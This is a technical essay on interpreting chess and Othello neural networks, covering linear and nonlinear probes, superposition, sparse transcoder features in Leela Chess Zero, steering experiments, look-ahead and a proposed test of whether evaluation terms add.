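In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), a year after their regression on NNUE, Pálsson and Björnsson compared ridge regression, a small neural network with two hidden layers, and a set of decision trees as probes on the same type of network. They first tried the probes on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed 768 numbers describing a chess position to 32 and recovered 99.7% of the original.

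All the information in the reconstruction must have passed through the narrow layer of 32 numbers. During training, the accuracy of detecting a white queen from the reconstruction rose or stayed at 100%. On the narrow layer, however, the linear probe's accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell, as if the network were losing information about the queen. The neural probe followed the true trend much better. A linear probe's accuracy can therefore fall because a network has compressed a concept rather than lost it, and this may also explain the terms whose linear scores fell in AlphaZero.

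Pálsson and Björnsson then asked whether a high probe score means that a concept matters. They trained a normal Stockfish network and six restricted ones, each without any positions that contained a certain concept. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the normal one, and its loss in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength, showed how important the concept was:

| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
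|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The probes scored almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although the bishop pair was worth twice as much. Across the six concepts, the correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.69 for the linear probe, 0.73 for the neural probe and 0.68 for the decision trees. Using the difference in accuracy between the normal and the restricted network instead raised the correlations to 0.83, 0.92 and 0.87. The paper concludes that judging importance by the accuracy of linear probes is "somewhat unreliable", and recommends more complex probes, along with retraining where feasible.

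The evidence against judging a concept's importance by probe accuracy is stronger than the evidence for the neural probe. With only six concepts, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.69 is about −0.3 to 0.96, so the differences between the three probes could easily be chance. The confusion of the bishop and knight pairs also affected all three probes. Both pairs are simple facts about the board, which a probe can detect even if they don't help the network win.

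Stronger probes also have a drawback, because they may compute the concept themselves. In Berliner's king example, a layer might have one unit for the game phase and another for the king's place. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe for their product (whether the king is well placed) scores zero, while a neural probe can score 1. The neural probe's score shows that the layer contains both factors, but the probe may have done the multiplication itself. In the extreme case, a probe that could work out legal moves would recover mobility perfectly from AlphaZero's input planes, before the network had done any computation.

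McGrath and colleagues kept their probes simple for this reason. In the 2022 paper, they interpret r² as measuring how much information about a concept is available to an observer who can only compute weighted sums. A rise in r² from the input to block 10 then means that the network has computed something that such an observer couldn't compute from the input. The comparison between layers is fair because every layer gets the same kind of probe, even though the limit on the observer is artificial.

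Restricting the probe to a weighted sum has some basis in the network's design, because every unit in the next block also starts by computing a weighted sum of activations. But in AlphaZero, a unit combines only a square and its immediate neighbours in one step, while a probe can combine all 64 squares at once. So even when a probe recovers a term easily, there may be no single unit in the next block that can compute it.

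A more flexible probe doesn't always score higher. Lomasov and colleagues' neural probe, which takes in the activations for the whole input, reached only 57–67% on ordinary chess positions, against 71–82% for their logistic regression and 77–86% for the sparse vectors. With suitable settings, the neural probe could behave almost exactly like the logistic regression, so its low scores must come from how it was fitted, probably from too little data and a penalty on all its weights. Lomasov and colleagues had at most 1,500 ordinary chess positions, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson used a million.

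## What if a concept is spread over many units or encoded nonlinearly?

A linear probe can fail to find a concept even when a layer's activations determine it completely, depending on how the network encodes the concept. The network may spread the concept over many units, use the same units for many concepts, or encode the concept so that only a nonlinear function can recover it. People often call all three "distributed", but they affect a linear probe very differently, as two-unit examples show.

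### Spread over units, but linear

Let m be a position's mobility score and k its king safety score, and suppose that they are independent and have the same variance. A layer has two units:

u₁ = m + k and u₂ = m − k.

Neither unit represents mobility on its own, since each predicts mobility with an r² of 0.5 and predicts king safety equally well. But (u₁ + u₂)/2 equals m, so a linear probe on both units predicts mobility with an r² of 1. Spreading a concept over units is therefore a problem for someone who inspects units one at a time, and for a probe whose sparsity penalty limits it to a few units, but not for an unrestricted linear probe.

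*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a real case in which a small network receives two pairs of objects. It has to output true if both pairs match or both differ, and false otherwise. Researchers suspected that the network first computes whether each pair matches, but they could not find separate groups of units for the two intermediate answers. They found the two answers after rotating the layer's activations, which means replacing the units with weighted sums of units, like (u₁ + u₂)/2 here.

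### More concepts than units

Superposition means that a layer encodes more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to overlap. Take three yes-or-no facts about a position, a, b and c, each equal to 1 if true and 0 if false, and two units:

u₁ = a − 0.5b − 0.5c and u₂ = 0.87b − 0.87c.

The three facts have directions 120 degrees apart. If a is true, u₁ is 1 when both other facts are false, 0.5 when one of them is true, and 0 when both are true. If a is false, u₁ is never above 0. A probe that outputs "yes" whenever u₁ exceeds 0.25 is therefore wrong only when all three facts are true. If each fact holds independently in 10% of positions, the probe is wrong in one position in a thousand.

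A linear regression on the same units predicts a with an r² of only two-thirds, however rare the facts are. Both results come from the same layer, so the score for a concept in superposition depends on whether the probe has to output a number or a yes-or-no answer. The overlap also destroys some information. Both units are 0 when all three facts are true and also when all three are false, so no probe can distinguish these cases.

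Concept directions are likely to overlap in AlphaZero's value head. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the head's first layer reduces the 16,384 activations of the network's body to 64. If that layer kept more than 64 independently varying concepts, their directions would have to overlap.

### Recoverable only by a nonlinear function

The last example comes from Othello, in which players place black and white discs. One unit is +1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The other is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is.

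| Disc belongs to | To move | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Colour of disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | White |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | White |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | Black |

The disc is black when the product of the units is +1. As with the product in Berliner's king example, a linear probe for the colour does no better than guessing if the four cases are equally common, while a probe that can multiply is always right.

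Some nonlinear relations hurt a linear probe much less. Stockfish 12's middlegame penalty for king danger is proportional to the square of king danger. Suppose a network had a unit for king danger itself, with values spread evenly between 0 and 2,048, and the squared formula applied over the whole range. A linear probe for the penalty would still reach an r² of 0.94, because the penalty rises whenever king danger does. Linear probes do worst where one quantity reverses the meaning of another, as the side to move does in the table.

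### Black and white, mine and yours

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves with legal moves. Its training data contained only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

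Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares in every layer, little better than the 27–29% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%. They were wrong on about 25% when fitted to the untrained network, so they could not work out the board by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network encoded the board, but not in a simple linear form.

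A rough calculation shows that the linear probes detected where the discs were but almost nothing about their colours. About 53% of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right on 53% + 23.5%, or about 76.5%, of squares. The linear probes were right on 77–80%.

The missing piece was the choice of labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best results over the layers, alongside the older probes, were these:

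| Probe | Labels | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The colour information that the nonlinear probes recovered was present in the activations. The activations encode whether each disc is "mine" or "yours" and also whose turn it is, so a probe with a hidden layer can combine the two to recover the colours, much as in the two-unit example. The network's task explains the "mine" and "yours" encoding, since a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour those are.

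Both teams checked that the network uses this information by changing the activations to flip one disc, then comparing its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. With the original activations, the predictions contained 2.7 errors on average. Li and colleagues reduced this to 0.12 by adjusting the activations in many small steps guided by the nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues reduced it to 0.10 by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. The linear description is therefore good enough to control the network's output as well as predict the labels.

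Later work supports the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" succeed even in a single-layer Othello-GPT, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear encoding as established. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the question to other types of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

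Even so, a nearly perfect probe for the board does not show that the network bases every prediction on the board. Nanda and colleagues found positions in which the network had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. These positions appeared from about the middle of the game and became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

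Whether an encoding is nonlinear therefore depends partly on the label. Colour is the product of ownership and turn, but ownership is also the product of colour and turn. If a network encoded colour and turn linearly but not their product, ownership ("mine" or "yours") would look nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues make the same point with an example from physics. If a network that computes gravity had a unit for the squared distance between two objects, one could call it a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of the quantity in Newton's law.

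Stockfish's terms are usually labelled as White's score minus Black's, which raises the same problem in AlphaZero. Relabelling a term as the mover's score minus the opponent's takes almost no work, and it should be done before concluding that a network encodes king safety or threats nonlinearly.

### Sparse features in Leela Chess Zero

A researcher can also look for directions in a network without choosing labels first. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square's 1,024 activations independently of the other squares. Lin and colleagues expected superposition to make individual neurons hard to interpret, so they trained a sparse substitute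 for each module.

The substitute for an MLP is called a transcoder. It takes the module's input x for one square and calculates

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E),
ŷ = W_D z + b_D.

The first step computes 16,384 numbers, one for each "feature", and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second step multiplies each remaining number by that feature's output vector and adds the results. Training makes ŷ as close as possible to the real module's output. The substitute for attention also has 16,384 features with 30 active on each square, but it computes each feature's number from other squares. There are sixteen times as many features as activations, so their directions have to overlap.

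Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 features they could interpret. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active.

| Where the feature is active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares with an opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's pieces that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
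| Squares that the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Queens that the players can exchange | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Squares where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| All squares, if the network's value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| All squares, if the network's value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Three chess players also rated how consistent the active squares of each feature were, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features and 3.73 for attention features, but only 2.05 for the MLP's own neurons. This is good evidence against looking for the network's concepts in its individual units.

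The features are still an imperfect guide to the network. The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in every module's output, but a sizeable part may be unexplained. Recall is also low, and a feature that is active on a tenth of the queen's mating squares is not the network's whole representation of that threat. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network divides such concepts more finely than their rules do, so that several features each cover some of the cases. Every feature is a single direction by construction, so the method assumes linear features and can't test whether nonlinear ones exist.

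### A sum of features that are not sums

The second transcoder equation is a weighted sum:

ŷ = b_D + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

where each d is a feature's output vector. Each substitute's output is therefore additive in its own features. It isn't additive in the features of earlier layers, or in the pieces on the board, because the first equation isn't. A feature with a strength of 5 passes on its 5 if fewer than 30 other features are stronger, and passes on nothing otherwise. Its input x also already includes the results of earlier layers, which went through the same kind of selection.

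One of Lin and colleagues' positions shows how strongly one feature can affect others. White can give checkmate by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, and a black rook on f7 doesn't defend that pawn. An early feature that marks squares defended by the opponent's rook is active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as though the rook did defend the pawn, four later features on h7 fell to zero, including one for queen checks supported along a diagonal. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. In a sum of terms, the defending rook would subtract a fixed amount and leave the queen's contribution unchanged, but here it removed much of that contribution.

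Lin and colleagues also report that the probability of a move changes almost linearly as they strengthen or weaken one feature, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. This doesn't show that the features add, because a product AB also changes linearly when A varies and B stays fixed. Showing that two features add would require changing both together and calculating the two-way contrast.

### Do the features resemble the engine's terms?

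Some features resemble ingredients of Stockfish's terms. Calculating material starts with detecting each piece, and calculating mobility starts with mapping the squares a knight, for example, can reach. Features for captures and checks correspond to parts of the threats and king safety terms. But Stockfish's terms are totals for a whole side, while nearly all the features in the table mark particular squares. None of the 21 features is a count of available moves or the difference between the two sides' scores.

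A linear probe could still recover mobility from such features by taking a weighted sum of the maps of reachable squares over the board. The probe would then be calculating a total that the network had not yet calculated. Its success would show that the network has the information needed to calculate mobility, but not that any later layer uses mobility as a single quantity.

The two value features come closest to something Stockfish calculates, but they correspond to its final score rather than to a term. They also divide that score unexpectedly, with one direction for nearly won positions and another for nearly lost ones. Both features are in the last layer. Lin and colleagues traced how earlier features affect the choice of move, not how they produce the value, so their results don't show which features raise or lower the value.

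The 21 features are also a tiny selection from the nearly half a million in the two substitutes in each of 15 layers, and Lin and colleagues chose examples they could explain. A feature for total mobility could be among the rest. Correlating every feature, summed over the board, with every Stockfish term would settle the question for this network.

### Concepts without engine labels

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* takes another route to concepts that nobody has named in advance. Its labels come from AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search produces the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it judges clearly worse. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are a layer's activations t moves into the better and the worse line, the method finds the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute weights that satisfies

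v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t up to T.

The vector then stands for something the preferred line has more of. In a second version, with the inequality reversed, it stands for something AlphaZero avoids.

Two filters removed most of the vectors. For the first, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept and tested it on new ones. They kept a concept only if the weaker version did not already apply it and could learn it this way, which eliminated 97.6%. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because AlphaZero's own games did not describe them better than human games did.

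Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They solved a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and solved a new set on the same concepts. The paper doesn't identify them in the results:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
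| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three players had 12 puzzles per set and the fourth had 16, so their scores rose by five, three, two and one puzzles. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the gains may have come from learning AlphaZero's general style or from an easier second set. The experiment with the weaker network did have such a control, and the network learned more from the positions for a concept than from random positions.

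The researchers also used regressions over many positions to look for links between their concepts and Stockfish's terms. One concept, involving provoking weaknesses and expanding on both sides of the board, had a strong link to the space term. Another had a negative link to king safety, and in its puzzles AlphaZero advances the pawns in front of its king or leaves the king in the centre. Such links are easy to find, since 29% of all possible links between concepts were statistically significant, but they suggest that a concept AlphaZero uses can span several of the engine's terms.

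When the researchers used the same kind of vector for labelled concepts, Stockfish's terms scored lowest. In the last layer before the network divides into heads, the vectors put 76% of test pairs in the right order for Stockfish's terms, against 92% for strategic themes from a test suite and 99% for the presence of a piece. Guessing would give about 50%. The scores varied widely between terms. The score for each side's mobility reached 100%, but the score for the difference in imbalance was only 50–60%, and it fell to 20–40% in the first layer of the value head.

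The comparison with pieces is unfair. For a piece, each pair consists of a position and the same position with that piece removed, so nothing else differs. For a Stockfish term, the researchers paired a random position from the top 5% with a random one from the other 95%. These two positions can differ in every other respect too, and they may barely differ in the term itself if one is just above the cutoff and the other just below. A few entries also look like artefacts. The endgame scores for space and for queens are identical in every layer, whether for White, Black or the difference, which would happen if those labels were zero in all positions. The weaker results for Stockfish's terms therefore don't establish that AlphaZero encodes them nonlinearly or lacks them.

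The paper calls its assumption that concepts are linear a strong one and acknowledges that it may miss nonlinear concepts. Finding useful linear concepts shows that some exist, but not what share of AlphaZero's knowledge they make up.

### Features that are not single directions

Researchers have found clear exceptions to linear encoding in other networks. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks developed "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position in the sequence.

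An example with a single number shows why a linear probe fails here. Suppose a symbol in first position adds 1 to the number and the same symbol in second position adds 0.1. The number is then 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1, and the symbol is in second position when the number is 0.1 or 1.1. No single threshold separates these two values from 0 and 1. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe explains 1% of the variation in whether the symbol is in second position, although the number determines this.

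Engels and colleagues (2025) found a milder exception in large language models, where some features need several dimensions and cannot be split into separate one-dimensional features. A linear probe can still read each coordinate of such a feature, but no single direction represents the whole feature.

Researchers disagree about what these findings imply. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet shown that a pretrained large language model encodes a variable nonlinearly and uses it in that form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite the same two findings, among others, as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. They also point out that there is no reason in principle to expect linear encoding from a network built from nonlinear steps. None of this evidence comes from a chess value network. The closest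 case is Othello, where an apparent exception to linear encoding disappeared when the labels changed.

### When the readout can do anything

Some concepts may be encoded nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues prove that allowing any nonlinear readout would make the results meaningless, even for experiments that change a network's activations instead of only reading them.

One test checks whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher transforms a layer's activations with a reversible function, called an alignment map, and picks some of the transformed numbers to stand for one of the algorithm's intermediate results. The researcher then replaces those numbers with the corresponding ones from a different input, reverses the transformation, and runs the rest of the network. The test succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce with its intermediate result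 swapped in the same way.

The theorem states that, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some alignment map passes this test perfectly. It assumes that there are at most countably many inputs, every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, every output can still be produced from each layer, and the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and set the activations to produce that answer, so the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

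One such map could show that a value network calculates mobility and king safety and then adds them. Another could show that the same network first calculates their sum and difference. Both tests would succeed as long as both algorithms produced the same outputs as the network.

Sutter and colleagues showed this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With a nonlinear map, the test gave almost perfect results even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the network that compares pairs of objects, rotations fitted the expected algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the first. A nonlinear map fitted it nearly perfectly in every layer, so the apparent difference between the layers depended on the restriction to rotations.

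The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data. The map's complexity is also informative, because simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. For the sentence task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. A researcher can therefore report how the score rises with the map's complexity and compare that curve with the one for an untrained network.

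Li and colleagues' nonlinear Othello probes had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on an untrained one. Their high accuracy therefore came from something the network had learned, even though a better choice of labels later made the probes' hidden layer unnecessary. A nonlinear probe for king safety would need the same comparison with an untrained network.

Geiger and colleagues also hold that a claim about a network's algorithm depends on which transformations the researcher allows. They propose judging that choice by how well the resulting account generalises and predicts. For chess, that would mean fixing the type of readout in advance and testing it on unfamiliar positions, such as ones where mobility favours one side and material favours the other.

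## Does the network use the terms, and does it use them separately?

A probe reads a layer's activations without changing them, so it can't show whether later layers use the information it recovers. Suppose one unit in a layer holds mobility, another holds king safety, and the later layers compute the output from the mobility unit alone. A probe can still recover king safety perfectly, and if the two terms are correlated in real games, king safety also correlates with the output. To discover that the output doesn't depend on king safety, a researcher has to change the king safety unit, leave the mobility unit alone and run the remaining layers. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* that an AlphaZero-style agent for the board game Hex didn't fully use some concepts that probes could detect.

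Changing activations in this way is called an intervention. If the output changes, the later layers respond to whatever the researcher altered, though that may not be the concept the researcher intended to change. If the output doesn't change, another part of the network may have supplied the same information.

### Puzzles that the last layer loses

Sandmann and colleagues made the interventions that come closest to Stockfish's terms, in a paper on Leela Chess Zero revised in November 2026. They first worked out which moves the network would choose at each of its 15 layers by setting the outputs of all later layers to zero and passing the result through the ordinary policy head. When these policies played one another, their ratings rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 2,268 for the complete network.

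In some chess puzzles, the correct move is the top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the output. In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen on b1 and give checkmate with a rook on the next move. Just before the last layer, the sacrifice has a probability of 57% and a quiet pawn move has 9%. At the output, both have 36%, with the pawn move very slightly ahead. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network's final choice is a quiet move in 68%. These errors don't come from the search that the network was trained to imitate. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average.

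To describe what changes between layers, they scored each layer's move probabilities by their effect on Stockfish 8's terms. For a term c and a position s, the score at layer l is

Δcˡ = Σₘ πˡ(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)],

where πˡ(m) is the probability that layer l gives to move m. Suppose a position has two legal moves, one that raises the player's king safety by 20 centipawns and one that lowers it by 40. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% scores 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = +2. A later layer that gives them 90% and 10% scores +14, a shift of 12 centipawns towards safety.

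Sandmann and colleagues averaged these scores over 10,000 positions from computer games. They labelled the terms from the point of view of the player to move, which avoids the problem with White-minus-Black labels. The early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the probabilities shift towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

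This measure shows which moves a layer favours, but not why. A network that had learned to castle only because castling brings a rook into play would also score well on king safety, so the shift could occur in a network that never computes king safety.

### Steering against safety

To test whether the shift causes the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues steered the network. For each term and layer, they calculated the gradient of the complete network's score Δc with respect to the layer's activations, which is the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. They averaged it over 10,000 positions and all 64 squares, which gave one list of 768 numbers, v, scaled to length 1. They then added a multiple of it to the activations h on every square:

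h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · v.

A negative α makes the network put less weight on the term. They tried values of α from −1.5 to 1.5, chose the best one on a random half of 10,000 puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

Without steering, the network solves 88.6% of the puzzles. The best result, 92.4%, came from steering the network away from reducing the opponent's threats, at the next-to-last layer with α = −0.5. The network then solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose this setting. Steering towards the player's own threats or towards attacks on the opponent's king also reached at least 91.8% at the best layer. Steering against the player's own king safety helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.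 Steering in random directions had much less effect.

A simpler explanation is that these directions just promote captures and checks. In 98% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards such moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 concepts separates these types of move from the alternatives. Concepts that separated them better also tended to recover more forgotten puzzles, with a rank correlation of 0.45. But the two threats concepts and the opponent's king vulnerability recovered clearly more puzzles than this relation predicts. The player's own king safety recovered only slightly more than predicted, so the simpler explanation remains plausible for that term.

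The experiment gives good evidence that a late preference for safe moves causes the network to fail many puzzles, but much weaker evidence that the network uses Stockfish's terms.

### What the gradient finds

The change in c that a move causes is a fact about chess and doesn't depend on the network's activations. The gradient therefore only involves the probabilities:

∇Δc = Σₘ [c(s after m) − c(s)] · ∇π(m).

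The direction for king safety is a mixture of the directions that make individual moves more likely, weighted by how much each move improves king safety. Calculating it doesn't require finding a king safety variable in the network. The number of pieces on light squares would also give a direction, and steering along it would change how often the network moves pieces to light squares. We should therefore expect steering to change a term's score, at least for small shifts. Steering also makes the network solve more puzzles, which is the more informative result.

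Before scaling to length 1, the direction for king safety plus threats is the sum of the directions for each term, whatever the network does with either term. The same is true of the weights of least-squares probes.

The directions for different terms can also overlap. Capturing a piece that attacks the king may improve material, king safety and the opponent's threats at once, so the probability of that capture enters all three gradients with a positive weight. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, a small step along one changes the average score for the other term by 60% as much as an equal step along that term's own direction. Several terms unrelated to safety also beat the random directions, as one would expect if their directions overlapped with those for threats. King safety works only in late layers, while the others also work in early ones, so the directions can't all be the same,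 but they could still have a large part in common.

Sandmann and colleagues call Stockfish's terms proxies, because nobody knows how the network represents safety. They write that the network "likely encodes features that do not map cleanly onto these concepts", and they don't claim to know how the preference for safe moves works inside it.

### Moves and values

Solving a puzzle depends on the policy head, whereas Stockfish's terms are parts of a value. Leela's value head receives the same final activations as the policy head but has its own layers and training target. In the queen sacrifice example, it gives Black an 8% chance of winning before the move and 99% after it. Over all forgotten puzzles, the average winning chance is 22% at the puzzle position and 76% after the solution. Both heads therefore fail to identify the win at first, and the value head usually identifies it one move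 later.

In normal use, the two heads agree well. Averaging the win probabilities after each legal move, weighted by how likely the policy is to play it, gives 23% for the forgotten puzzles, close to the direct estimate of 22%. Training produced this agreement, but it may not hold when someone alters the activations. We therefore can't infer from the share of puzzles solved how much a shift in king safety would change the network's estimate of who will win, or whether that change would depend on mobility.

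### Look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence that Leela's policy network represents future moves, which no static evaluation term does. In one of the paper's puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. Working out that the rook will go to h4 two moves later (counting each side's move separately) helps in choosing the knight move. Stockfish's threats term cannot express this because it scores what the pieces attack now.

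Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the solution no longer works, then copied the activations of a single square from the second run into the first. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Among squares unconnected with the first move, the third move or the alteration, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

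They also found an attention head, L12H12, that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The 22,500 puzzles were ones that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, so the results don't show how often look-ahead matters in ordinary positions.

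Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines and found effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. Probes could detect the opponent's replies, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when a reply landed on a square that no other move in the line used. Cruz also tested positions with two lines of about equal strength. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it compares the lines. Cruz couldn't determine whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

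If the network compares lines, its output may contain strong interactions even when it scores each final position as a simple sum. The same happens when an engine that only counts material searches one move ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues found the same signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles, so the network computes at least part of the solution and then plays something else. They came closest to testing whether two effects add when they cut two connections at once. They did this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles where look-ahead was at work and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. Also cutting the corresponding connection in another head, L13H3, raised this to 44.4%.

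They conclude that the second head partly backs up the first. Confirming this would require the figure for cutting L13H3 alone, which they don't give. If it were 14.5%, the two effects would add up on this measure. If it were lower, each head would be partly making up for the loss of the other. Even then, counting changes of the top move is a crude measure, because it misses large drops in a move's probability when the move stays on top.

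### Shifting two terms together

The direct way to find out whether a network uses mobility and king safety separately is to shift each one alone, then both together, and compare the effects on the value. No study of a game network seems to have done this. Zhou and colleagues measured joint effects on a value network, but they did so by removing stones from the board. Lin and colleagues measured how switching off one sparse feature in Leela changes another, which doesn't show whether the two features' effects on the output add. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) steers a Leela-type network on puzzles about forks, pins and skewers, but it targets the correct move rather than the value.

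For Leela, the test could go as follows. The value head gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so a natural log-odds scale is

u = ln(P(win)/P(loss)).

This equals the difference between two of the head's last three numbers, each of which is a weighted sum of 128 activations. The effects of shifting those activations would therefore add exactly, whatever the shifts stood for. The researcher has to shift an earlier layer instead, so that nonlinear steps still follow the shift.

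The next step is to find the two directions. They could overlap, and adding both would then count the common part twice. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that in language models the directions for a casual and an empathetic tone have a cosine of 0.46, and those for concise and expert writing have a cosine of −0.45, so adding directions can exaggerate an effect or cancel it. One remedy, which *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares with others, is to subtract from the second direction its component along the first. The first direction still keeps the whole common part, so the result depends on which term comes first.

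A regression treats the two terms alike. With c₁ for mobility and c₂ for king safety, both from the point of view of the player to move, the researcher fits the activations z as

z ≈ z₀ + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + further terms for material and game phase.

The vector d₁ is the average change in the activations when mobility rises by one unit and the other quantities stay the same. Before looking at the network's value output, the researcher should use probes on a later layer to check that adding d₁ raises mobility and leaves king safety roughly unchanged, and that adding d₂ raises king safety and leaves mobility roughly unchanged.

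Then come four runs on each position: without a shift, with each shift alone and with both. Their two-way contrast separates an additive result from an interacting one, as two invented examples show:

| Result | No shift | Mobility only | King safety only | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Interacting | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.40 | +0.50 |

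In both rows, shifting mobility alone adds 0.30 and shifting king safety alone adds 0.40. In the second row, shifting both together adds 1.20 instead of 0.70.

The test needs thousands of positions. The researcher should report the spread of the contrast as well as its average, because positive and negative contrasts can cancel each other out.

It also needs random directions for comparison, because parts of the network make any two shifts interact. Leela repeatedly rescales each square's activations to a standard size. Suppose two shifts are each half as long as the activations (the size of the best steering shift) and at right angles to them and to each other. In a simplified calculation, the rescaling shrinks the original activations by 10.6% after one shift and by 18.4% after both, rather than the 21.2% expected if the effects simply added. The rescaling would cause this difference whatever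 the shifts represented. The random directions should resemble the ways real activations vary, since the network may barely respond to others, and a small contrast between them would then mean little.

### Reading the outcome

A result is additive if each shift alone clearly changes the value and the contrast stays close to zero in nearly all positions and at several strengths. The first condition matters because two directions that don't affect the value also have a contrast of zero.

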